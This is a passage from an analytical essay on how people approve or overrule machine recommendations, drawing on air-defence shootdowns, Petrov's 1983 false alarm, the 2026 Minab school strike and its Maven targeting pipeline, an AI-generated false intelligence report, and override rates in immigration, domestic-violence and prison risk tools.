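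The adviser's testimony is the best evidence for aversion, but it shows only that he preferred people to data. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he said, meaning colleagues he had found reliable. He also said he had no reason to doubt those colleagues, and he can hardly have distrusted readings he hadn't looked at. He behaved more like the Kunduz gunship crew, who believed the controller on the ground over their own sensors. The F-14 label began with a machine's signal that the Vincennes crew accepted too readily.

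Medical experts whom the Navy brought in suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress misperceives whatever doesn't fit the story they expect. The crew was under stress, since a gun had jammed and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown loose objects around the room. They also had several reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the holiday weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Fourteen months earlier, the crew of the frigate USS Stark had held their fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors.

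In Cox's more mechanical explanation of the altitude error, Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a Navy jet that was descending to land on a distant carrier. When Rogers asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. If so, the crew trusted the system's data but had looked up the wrong track number. This could explain one bad answer, but it less easily explains the petty officer's repeated reports, because the ranges he gave matched the airliner's.

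The frigate USS Sides provides a rough comparison. Its captain, David Carlson, was in the same waters and had also heard that the contact was an F-14. He saw that it was climbing gradually and detected no fighter radar. He pointed his own missile radar at the aircraft, got no reaction, and concluded that it was an airliner. Carlson wasn't in a gunfight and the aircraft wasn't flying at him, so he could weigh the evidence more calmly. The difference fits the explanation based on stress and expectation better than one based on distrust of computers. But Carlson kept his conclusion to himself. According to Cox, he assumed that the Vincennes, with its better radar, could see more than he could. He was also under Rogers's tactical command. Confidence in Aegis may therefore have prevented a warning that was the passengers' best chance.

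Each diagnosis calls for a different remedy. A navy that blames aversion to automation will teach crews to trust the system, as the Army taught the men who shot down the Tornado. Crowe's remedies were better suited to the case. He wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and a senior officer to confirm reports that change the assessment of a target just before firing.

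### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Petrov is the usual example of someone rightly overruling a machine. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when satellites reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Keating writes that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors. By Petrov's own account, he telephoned them and said it was a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as rocket flames.

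Nearly everything known about Stanislav Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. He said he knew the warning system's weaknesses because he had helped write its instructions, and he thought the military had rushed it into service. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so a warning of only five made no sense to him. Ground radar showed nothing, although missiles launched from America would not have come into its view for several more minutes. He had minutes to judge the warning and report it, and he could not launch anything himself.

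Stanislav Petrov, who reported the 1983 Soviet missile warning as a false alarm, said he had never been sure and put the odds at about even. His superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for not filling in the log during the alarm. He left the service soon afterwards, and accounts differ on whether he was forced out. Nobody can know whether a different report would have led to war, because other officers and finally the Soviet leader would still have had to decide.

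Petrov doubted the alarm because he assumed that an American first strike would involve many more than five missiles. If Washington had planned to open with a handful of missiles aimed at Moscow, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack. The crew of the Vincennes also judged the evidence by what they expected an attack to look like, but their expectation matched the alarm.

### The operator's shrinking job

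In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that accidental shootdowns of civilian and friendly aircraft result from decades of handing tasks to machines. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied four that had shot down such aircraft. They write that as software took over, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, and their roles became "minimal but impossibly complex". Operators do little for most of a shift, then have seconds to find a fault in a process they haven't been following.

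They set three conditions for meaningful control, in addition to the power to abort. Operators must understand how the system picks targets and where it goes wrong, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's choice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions. They didn't know about the misclassification problem, couldn't see the wider air picture, and had been trained to trust the system's classification. Hawley describes the same problem from inside the Army, and in an essay for CNAS, a Washington think tank, he warns that the role left to humans can be hard to prepare for and perform.

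The Vincennes fits that account less well, because its crew identified the aircraft themselves and had too much to do. Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014, also fits poorly, since the launcher seems to have been operating without its usual command vehicle and radar. Better information might have helped both crews, but neither case shows automation excluding people from the decision.

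Bode and Watts worry that armed forces have come to accept human operators' reduced role as normal, while diplomats negotiate over "meaningful human control" as if the standard were still undecided. Although they favour a treaty and their case studies all involve failures, the Patriot history supports them on this point. The Army had an operator in place, but for years nobody established what that person could do.

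### Comparing the three decisions

| | Tornado, 2003 | Vincennes, 1988 | Petrov, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine showed | A missile (false) | An aircraft climbing (true) | Five missiles (false) |
| What the person did | Fired | Fired | Reported a false alarm |
| Independent information | Almost none | Another ship's correct view, never sent | Radar that could not yet see missiles |
| Time | About a minute | About four minutes after the captain first heard of the threat | Minutes |
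| Competence | No practice with false alarms | First Aegis cruiser in such confined waters | Knew the system's faults |
| Authority | Could hold fire | Could hold fire, and did once | Could only advise |
| Consequence for the decision-maker | No finding of negligence | No discipline | Reprimand |

Petrov's clearest advantage was competence, which an institution can develop through training. The Army knew about Patriot's errors and could easily have taught its operators about them. Petrov's limited authority may also have helped, because calling the alarm false left the final decision to others. An approver may find it easier to refuse when refusal prompts another check than when it cancels a strike outright.

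Extra time did less. Rogers had perhaps four times as long as the Patriot crew and spent much of it on the gunboats.

The captain of the Vincennes fared better than the captain of the Stark. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no one aboard the Vincennes faced discipline. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that Crist reported an administrative censure of one person and that the defense secretary ordered it withdrawn. Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour. The Navy had reprimanded the captain of the Stark, who retired early. His ship had also failed to ready its defences, so he wasn't punished for careful restraint. Still, a captain comparing the two careers would conclude that shooting was safer for his own.

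### Why refusals leave so little trace

Inquiries tend to follow when a crew accepts a false report, because the result may be wreckage and deaths. Rejecting a false report usually leaves nothing to investigate, so such decisions rarely reach an official report. Petrov's story stayed secret until the 1990s. The Register quotes someone who remembered a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, running in and shouting "Don't shoot!"

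The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft in 2003. Two inquiries followed cases in which crews believed false missile tracks. The same two inquiries would have followed whether crews had rightly ignored two other false tracks or two hundred, although crews would have believed half of the false tracks in the first case and about 1 percent in the second.

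Inquiries can also push the next crew towards the opposite mistake. After the Stark waited too long to act, the Navy gave captains more freedom to fire first, and the Vincennes sailed under these rules. Cox briefly mentions that on 2 July 1988, the day before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the cruiser USS Halsey warned two Iranian aircraft by radio near the same strait, and they turned away.

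## What approvers could see: the Iran war of 2026

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and little information from outside their own battery. The Americans who planned the first strikes on Iran in February 2026 had satellite images, several intelligence databases and target lists going back decades, and their missiles still hit a primary school. Unnamed officials have since described the Pentagon's internal inquiry to reporters, so outsiders can work out roughly what evidence the target was based on when somebody approved it.

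### From a database entry to an approval

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System, began with a narrower aim. The journalist Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that its first chief chose computer vision, which identifies objects in camera footage, because he wanted a project to demonstrate the future of war. The present system combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation whose sources include officials who took part in the inquiry.

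A fixed site such as a naval base usually enters the process as an old record. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential enemy locations, and each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. During planning for the war, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Anthropic's Claude scanned and summarised documents for Maven. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) likened choosing a target in Maven to using a food-delivery app that recommends what to order.

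Staff also have to check that the proposed targets serve the operation's aims. Preparing a target list once took hours, and Bloomberg's sources said Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. According to Albergotti, reviewers check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. After the legal review, a three-star commander is usually responsible for approval. Nobody has said publicly who approved the school as a target.

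American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had chosen the opening targets beforehand, so the average of 86 seconds per target doesn't measure how long each one was reviewed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Claude may only have been picking them from a list that people had compiled years earlier.

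The Israeli army said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. Together they hit about 8,900 targets in roughly the first two weeks. If that work covered all of these targets, and "thousands" meant 5,000, they spent an average of about 34 minutes on each one, including the time it took to find it.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February, a few hours into the war, teachers at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab were calling parents to pick up their children when the building blew up. Bloomberg reported that two Tomahawk missiles struck the school and its grounds, but AP (2026) still considered the number of munitions unknown after its own reconstruction in July.

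The sources also differ on how many people died. In March, the Post reported that Iranian state media had given a toll of at least 175. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156 in early April, including 120 students and 26 teachers. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. AP found no complete list of the victims.

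The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of the base. Over about ten years, the American record of the base became increasingly inaccurate.

| When | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | New walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the base | A Guard facility |
| 2017–2018 | Commercial images show a play area, a football pitch and brightly painted walls | No correction |
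| 2019 | The changes are several years old | An analyst notes them in a tool with no link to the target database |
| 2022 | More walls separate a clinic from the buildings around it | No correction |
| February 2026 | Pupils attend on the first morning of the war | Still a Guard facility, and a recommended target for the first day |

The analyst who wrote the 2019 note had done what a reviewer should do. But no one choosing targets from the main database would have seen it, so the analyst had no way to stop anything. It's not clear how strong the analyst's doubt was. The Decoder's headline describes a note "saying one was a school", whereas Bloomberg mentions only remarks about modifications to the site. Even the weaker version would have given an approver a reason to ask for a new picture.

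According to The Decoder, reviewers went over the building several times, but nobody updated the database, MIDB. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. One person familiar with the process told the Post that either Central Command's intelligence staff or the DIA was probably responsible for the Minab entry. If insiders aren't sure which office is responsible for an entry, each office could easily leave it to the other.

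The New York Times found that targeting officials had relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. That would date the images to about early 2019, but by then the school's walls, entrances and play area had been visible in commercial images for at least a year. The images may have been older than reported, or too coarse to show these features. Or someone may have looked at the school and taken it for a naval facility because the entry was labeled that way. In that case, a newer image might not have helped unless the person looking at it was willing to question what the building was.

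The Post describes vetting and human sign-off as requirements, while The Decoder calls vetting optional. Both can be right if every target needs some human review but not formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip formal vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started formal vetting of this target.

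### Old data, software or haste

Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti argued that people were to blame. The compound was a fixed site that had probably been on American lists for years, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts had overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people. A former senior defence official also warned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved.

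The argument about where the error came from has held up. Bloomberg's later account also starts with a record that people had made and other people had failed to correct. The claim that AI would have avoided the error is weaker, because Maven was in use and did not prevent it. Software might well have found the school if somebody had set it to compare each entry with recent images and an internet search.

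Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, though it's not clear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements may be true, and if so the arrangement was dangerous, because analysts could relax in the belief that the software was checking the records, while the company regarded that as the government's job. Skitka's students made a similar mistake when they treated a silent monitor as proof that nothing had happened, although her monitor was designed to raise the alarm.

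The argument against blaming haste is that the entry had been wrong for about ten years, and for most of that time nobody was in a hurry. Reviewers who had months to look at the site didn't correct the entry, so it is hard to be confident that another week in February would have helped.

But reviewers also have the strongest reason to order a new picture at the last review, because a wrong label that has done no harm for ten years is about to get people killed. The officials said the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. Three people familiar with American vetting told the Post that older targets may not have received updated checks because of the speed and scale of the operation. Haste would then explain why nobody removed the school from the list, though it may have had nothing to do with how the school got there.

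Checking the targets against recent images would have taken fairly little time. If an analyst takes ten minutes to find and look at a recent image of a site, 1,000 targets take about 167 hours. Central Command's civilian-harm team could have done this in about two days with the ten members it had before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts, but the one member left afterwards would have needed a month of working days. The team did not review the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve it in planning.

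United Nations investigators were harsher in September, concluding that American forces had broken a duty to take every feasible step to check what the building was, and that this "went beyond negligence". They also saw reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime. Much of the evidence needed for the check was commercially available, so it is hard to argue that checking was not feasible.

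The best way to judge the effect of haste would be the number of targets reviewers removed from the list in the last days before the war, but that figure is not public. If they removed forty, the review was working but made one serious mistake. The review was probably superficial if they removed none of the more than a thousand targets on the list, some of which were decades old.

### An unpublished inquiry and a new check

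The Pentagon began its full investigation in March, and officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the report would not be published until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The causes of the strike were still not public on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic. There is no sign that the Pentagon has published the report since.

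A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. In October the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, so the 30 days might not start for some time.

Until the report appears, the account of what approvers saw comes from anonymous people with reputations at stake. Officers have some reason to blame software and staff cuts, and Palantir has an obvious reason to blame the data. The dated satellite images are firmer evidence because anyone can check them. None of these accounts describes what appeared on the approver's screen, which remains the least certain part.

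Palantir has changed Maven since the strike. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the software can now "re-review underlying intelligence" to look for anything that would disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The person said it had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or how many were false alarms.

This is a sensible change, and it brings Maven closer to what some staff thought it already did. How much it would have helped at Minab depends on what it can search. If it reads only the sources already connected to Maven, it would still miss a note in an unlinked tool. The new check also makes it easier to take the absence of a warning as confirmation that nothing is wrong. An approver would need to know whether the software had found a problem, which records it had searched, and how old those records were.

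### A false report in the right format

Unlike the Minab entry, which was once true, the intelligence report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship during the same war was apparently never true. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (AFP, 2026) reports that CNN based its 18 September 2026 account on four anonymous sources.

An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The analyst didn't notice the mistake, used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command. It was formatted like any other report,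 and commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at the report more closely. They worked out that AI had generated its contents and that the cargo was something else, and they stopped the operation.

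Officials did refuse in time, but the public accounts don't explain what made them look again, which is the most useful thing an army could learn from the episode. They may have distrusted the report's wording, or someone may have thought that boarding a Chinese ship deserved a second look whatever the report contained. A routine strike on a warehouse would not get a second look for that reason. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets.

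The format probably contributed to the error. A properly formatted intelligence report used to take a trained person some time to write, so the format was weak evidence that somebody had thought about the contents. Software can now produce the same format in seconds from a conclusion nobody has checked, so commanders who had learned to trust it were relying on a signal that no longer meant much.

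Israeli commanders had a similar problem. The Washington Post's 2024 investigation found that staff did not always tell senior commanders whether a recommendation came from an algorithm. Commanders need to know the source to ask the right questions. If an informant says a man belongs to Hamas, the commander can ask whether the informant has met him or owes him money. If a program gives the man a high score, the useful questions are what raised the score and which kinds of people the program tends to misidentify, such as police officers or relatives of fighters.

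Hiding the origin of reports also undermines any rule that requires a minimum number of sources, such as the Israeli army's reported early requirement of two human-derived sources. A commander who can't tell which reports came from people can't check whether the staff followed that rule, and may count two outputs of one program as two independent sources.

A label reading "AI-generated" would be easy to add but would probably help only a little. In the West Point experiment, it made almost no difference to the cadets whether they thought their adviser was an AI or a human. A label that included the program's error rate for that kind of target would be more useful to an approver, if anyone had measured it.

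### Five levels of access

These cases suggest a way to grade what an approver receives. Each level in the table includes the ones above it, and the last column shows what that level would probably have revealed about the school.

| Level | What the approver gets | What it would have shown at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | A site and a request to approve | Nothing |
| Score | A rank or a probability | A high priority, because the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list |
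| Summary | A paragraph on what the target is and why it matters | A Guard naval facility |
| Source records with dates | The database entry, the images and when someone last checked each | Old images and possibly no recent check |
| Means to query what is missing | New images, searches of other databases, a person to ask | A playground, and perhaps the 2019 note |

A score can mislead an approver who doesn't know what it measures. Maven ranked targets by importance, so a headquarters of the Guard's navy would rank high, but the rank doesn't measure how likely the building is to still be a headquarters. A busy approver could read "priority 1" as "certain" without noticing the mistake.

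The summary is the most misleading level because it seems informative. A conscientious approver might have a whole hour to review the Minab target, using a file built from the database entry. She would find that striking the target serves the operation, and the lawyer would confirm that a Guard naval facility is a lawful target. The coordinates would match the building in the entry. The estimate of civilian deaths would be low, because whoever made it presumably believed the building was military and didn't expect a hundred children to be inside. All of these answers depend on the entry being correct. She would approve the strike, and a second hour with the same file would not change her mind.

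A more suspicious approver might refuse more often, but she would do no better with this file. Nothing in it distinguishes the school from a real naval building with the same kind of entry, so she would approve both or refuse both. Albergotti similarly argues that the actual reviewers had little reason to doubt the target if they had only outdated information. That partly excuses them and shifts responsibility to whoever decided what they would see.

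Adding the date of each entry's last check is easy and would help an approver find mistakes much faster. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 entries have not been checked for five years and that 5 percent of those buildings have changed use, compared with half a percent of the other 600. The list then contains 20 wrong entries among the old ones and 3 among the recent ones. Without dates, an approver who wants to find all 23 mistakes has to order an image of every site, which takes 167 hours at ten minutes each. With dates, she can order images of only the old ones, which takes 67 hours and could find 20 of the 23.

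The false report about the Chinese ship was brand new, so its date would not have exposed it. An approver would have needed to trace the claim about the cargo back to the manifest, or phone the analyst and ask how they knew. Some officials did something like this when aircraft were already in the air.

The ability to ask questions is the highest level of access, but an approver has to suspect something before she uses it. She won't search for a 2019 note in a tool she has never heard of. An army could avoid relying on suspicion by requiring a recent image for approval. An entry without one would then fail by default, and the approver wouldn't have to explain why it bothered her. In the example, a commander who refused to spend the 67 hours would have to start the war with 600 targets instead of 1,000.

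## Enforcement records: how often officers reject the machine

The Pentagon has not said how many targets its reviewers removed before the first strikes on Iran. Immigration agencies, prisons and police forces keep comparable figures, which sometimes become public through an audit, a lawsuit or a leak.

| System | What it produces | To accept | To refuse | Refusals on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
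| US Risk Classification Assessment | Advice on detaining an immigrant | Agree, then a supervisor reviews | Justify it in writing | 21.9% in 2012–13, 7.6% in 2014 |
| VioGén, Spain | A risk rating for a woman who has reported abuse | Keep the rating | Raise it by hand | About 5% |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | A risk rating for a prisoner | Confirm the rating | Change the rating | 5% or less |
| IPIC, United Kingdom | The next step against a migrant | One click, reportedly | Written reason, reportedly | Unpublished |
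| Face recognition, US police | Possible names for a face | Pursue the lead | Drop it | Nobody counts |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang | People to investigate | Detain them | Rule out suspicion | Unpublished |

### The American detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) built the Risk Classification Assessment to make its detention decisions more consistent. An officer works through up to 178 questions about the person in custody, which adds 15 to 30 minutes to the interview. The original version then recommended detention, detention with the chance of release on bond, or release under supervision. In some complicated cases it made no recommendation and left the choice to a supervisor.

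DHS OIG's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a report by the inspector general of ICE's parent department, covers 228,095 decisions from July 2012 to December 2013. Officers overrode the tool in 21.9 percent of them. The overrides look less like healthy independence when sorted by direction.

| Tool's recommendation | Decisions | Detained without bond | Detained, eligible for bond | Released |
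|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | 119,674 | 98.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Detain, eligible for bond | 64,892 | 66.2% | 27.6% | 6.2% |
| Release | 1,558 | 16.2% | 17.1% | 66.7% |
| None | 41,971 | 41.9% | 28.6% | 29.5% |

About 87 percent of the overrides made the outcome harsher, and nearly all of those took away the chance of bond. When the tool recommended detention without bond, officers disagreed 2 percent of the time. When it made no recommendation, they offered bond or release in 58 percent of cases. The two groups of cases differed, so the gap doesn't measure the tool's influence, but the 58 percent shows that officers were willing to let people out.

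The override rate fell to 7.6 percent in the first eight months of 2014, after ICE changed the tool's scoring to make its advice better fit the agency's priorities. ICE cited the lower rate as evidence of progress. The inspector general objected that ICE seemed to be measuring whether the tool matched decisions officers would have made anyway.

An agency can easily lower its override rate by changing what the tool recommends. If ICE had rewritten the tool in 2012 to recommend detention without bond for everyone it had marked as eligible for bond, and officers had made exactly the same decisions, the override rate would have been 10.9 percent instead of 21.9 percent.

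Nobody knows how often the tool's advice was wrong. DHS OIG found that ICE did not track how many people recommended for release absconded, or how often immigration judges offered bond to people ICE had refused to release. ICE answered that it had never meant the tool to predict what judges would do. It also said some overrides were "even desirable" and that supervisors had to keep their discretion.

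ICE then removed the milder options. According to an analysis of the agency's records in a court declaration for a 2020 lawsuit by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020), the tool stopped recommending bond in about February 2015 and release in about June 2017. The Department of Homeland Security said it removed "release" to fit President Trump's executive order on border security, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The order called for an end to "catch and release".

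Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the impact of the second change, which took effect on 5 June 2017. ICE also made the tool refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors. From then on, the tool recommended detention in more than 90 percent of cases. People arrested just before and just after that date should have been similar, so a sudden jump in detention would suggest that the software caused it. The share of people released, with or without bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent.

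Officers rejected detention advice only slightly more often than before, although the tool now recommended detention for people it would previously have recommended for release. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule the few releases that officers ordered.

The result is good evidence that ICE could change policy by changing software, but weaker evidence of automation bias, because officers may have obeyed the new version as an order from headquarters. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of the same tool in the New York area, concluded that officers had manipulated it and subjected low-risk immigrants to blanket detention, which came to define the Trump administration's no-release policy there. Hausman also couldn't separate the effect of removing "release" from the effect of new flight-risk scores introduced at the same time.

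Hausman's comparison with criminal courts supports the obedience explanation. Before the change, ICE officers overrode release recommendations well over half the time and detention recommendations almost never. In one study of bail decisions, judges overrode 12 percent of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. Judges have their own prejudices, and the cases differ, but judges don't need a supervisor's approval to release someone. Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain the pattern.

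The 2020 lawsuit argued that detention decisions had become a rubber stamp, breaching the duty to decide each case individually. ICE's New York spokesperson told The Intercept (2020) that she would not comment on pending litigation.

In a later audit, the inspector general treated refusals as the problem. Of 339,478 people the tool recommended detaining in fiscal 2022 and 2023, ICE released 11,754, or about 3 percent, according to HSToday. In 190 of 266 sampled releases, officers and supervisors had not adequately justified the decision. The requirement to write reasons had evidently not produced good ones, though it may still have deterred some officers from overriding the tool. The audit also found that ICE had skipped the assessment for a third of detainees in fiscal 2023, and that the office overseeing the tool had disbanded in January 2017, a few months before the tool stopped recommending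 release. ICE agreed to appoint a new office and write formal guidance.

The tool may matter less now because of guidance ICE issued in July 2025, described in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants*. Where the agency regards detention as mandatory, officers have no release decision to make.

### Risk ratings in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports abuse by a partner or former partner, police fill in a questionnaire, and software called VioGén rates her risk of further violence. Her protection depends on the rating, ranging from occasional discreet checks at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. The officer approving the rating should therefore worry most about giving her too little protection. An officer who thinks the danger is greater can raise the rating by hand, but a 2014 study found that officers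 kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

The same 95 percent figure appears in an external audit, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, and Spanish officials gave it to the New York Times a decade later. These may be three separate measurements, or one old measurement repeated, in which case nobody outside the ministry knows the current rate.

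The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of the Times investigation, gives the best public evidence of errors in the risk ratings. About 8 percent of women rated at negligible risk, and 14 percent of those rated at low risk, reported being harmed again. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after an assessment of their risk. A judicial review examined 98 of these killings and found that 55 of those 98 victims had been rated at negligible or low risk.

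Of the 98 victims, 55 were rated in the bottom two levels, but how poor a result that is depends on how many of all assessed women get those ratings. If 85 percent do, random ratings would have put about 83 of the 98 victims in those levels, so the software would be doing much better than chance. If half do, it would be doing no better than chance. In either case, 247 deaths in more than five million evaluations is about one in 20,000, so an officer could work with VioGén for a whole career without having a fatal case to learn from.

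Officers raised the rating less often when they felt overworked, according to audit findings reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The auditors also warned that without clear instructions on when to intervene, a woman's rating could depend on who took her statement. Only 35 percent of the women in the audit knew their rating, which makes it hard for the women, who have the most information, to object to it.

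The Interior Ministry had refused to open its databases to the auditors, although Eticas (2024), a foundation that examines algorithms, had offered to do the audit confidentially and for free. The ministry then dismissed the audit as lacking academic rigour because it rested on 31 interviews, according to an elDiario.es report copied in the AI Incident Database. That criticism of the claim about overwork is fair, but it is odd coming from the ministry, which had withheld better data. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has run VioGén since its early days, defended officers' reliance on it. He told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust it, and that it reduces bias in their judgement. Spain has since introduced a second version, VioGén 2.

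The RisCanvi algorithm rates prisoners in Catalonia, and prison staff use the rating when they decide on parole, short releases and transfers. Psychologists, social workers and others interview each inmate every six months and enter the answers. About a hundred "validators" then confirm or change the result. Euronews (2024) reported that the tool affected about 7,713 people as of 2022. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Jordi Camps of the Catalan justice department, who said that the validators' conclusion matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more".

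For RisCanvi there are also published error figures, from an official report of 2014. It gave a sensitivity of 77 percent, meaning that 77 of every 100 prisoners who reoffended had been rated medium or high risk. Its specificity was 57 percent, so 43 of every 100 who did not reoffend had been rated medium or high too. Of all the prisoners with those ratings, 82 percent did not reoffend. (Both AlgorithmWatch and Eticas seem to have turned one of these percentages round, which is easy to do.)

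These numbers fit together if about 11 percent of the prisoners reoffended. Among 1,000 such prisoners:

| | Rated medium or high | Rated low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 85 | 25 | 110 |
| Did not reoffend | 383 | 507 | 890 |

Of the 1,000 ratings, 408 turned out to be wrong. Validators who changed 5 percent of the ratings would have changed 50, which would have corrected about 12 percent of the errors even if every change was right. When the number of errors is known, the override rate gives the maximum number that reviewers could have caught.

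The calculation is too harsh on the validators. A medium rating isn't a prediction that a man will reoffend, and nobody could have identified in advance all 383 who didn't. The error figures come from a sample of 410 prisoners who got temporary release in 2010, and the prison service has since revised the tool. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If so, more overrides could keep more people in prison.

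A prisoner has little chance of contesting the rating, because Spanish judges hold that the prison administration makes the decision and the algorithm only informs it. That position is harder to defend under the EU court's reasoning in the SCHUFA case, which treated a credit score as the decision itself when lenders nearly always followed it. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of 7,302 prisoners involved in violence between 2017 and 2022 had no valid rating at the time. Catalonia planned to update the algorithm in 2025.

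### Reasons for refusing, none for accepting

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies fixed rules to migrants' records and recommends what officials should do next. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* says these recommendations inform decisions on detention and removal. The campaign group spent a year filing freedom-of-information requests to learn how the tool worked.

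The Guardian reported in November 2024, based on the released documents, that officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but can accept one by clicking a button. Similarly, the ICE tool requires an explanation only from those who disagree with it.

Disagreeing takes a little extra time in each case, and the time adds up. Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day and needs five minutes to explain a rejection. Rejecting one in ten would add half an hour of work a day compared with approving all 60. If the official approved them all and six were wrong, the official's own record would look no worse.

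There is a decent case for asking officers who override the machine to give reasons. People override machines out of prejudice as well as insight, and without a written reason the agency can't tell the two apart or find out where the tool keeps failing. But the same argument applies to acceptance, which can also be lazy or prejudiced. Lawyers for detained migrants, quoted by Privacy International, say officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving any reasons, so a detainee who wants to challenge the decision has no reasoning to dispute.

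Agencies would probably do better to require the form before the harsher action, whatever the software advised. Hausman cites Jonathan Mummolo's study of street stops in New York. After the police began to require more documentation for stops, officers made fewer of them, and a larger share of their searches turned up contraband. The extra paperwork seems to have deterred the weakest stops. An immigration agency could likewise ask officers for two sentences of reasons before every detention and let them release people with a click, though it would then have to accept some careless releases.

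The Home Office told the Guardian that IPIC follows rules and is not AI, and that a person remains responsible for each decision. In an earlier submission quoted by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), it said that the tool saves staff time searching for the next case to work on. Letting the tool choose which file to open first is less harmless than it sounds if officials also take the step it recommends. Only the rejection rate, which the Home Office has not published, could show how often they do.

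Privacy International complained to the ICO, Britain's data regulator, on 18 August 2025. It said that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, Computer Weekly reported. The ICO does not appear to have ruled yet.

### Face matches treated as proof

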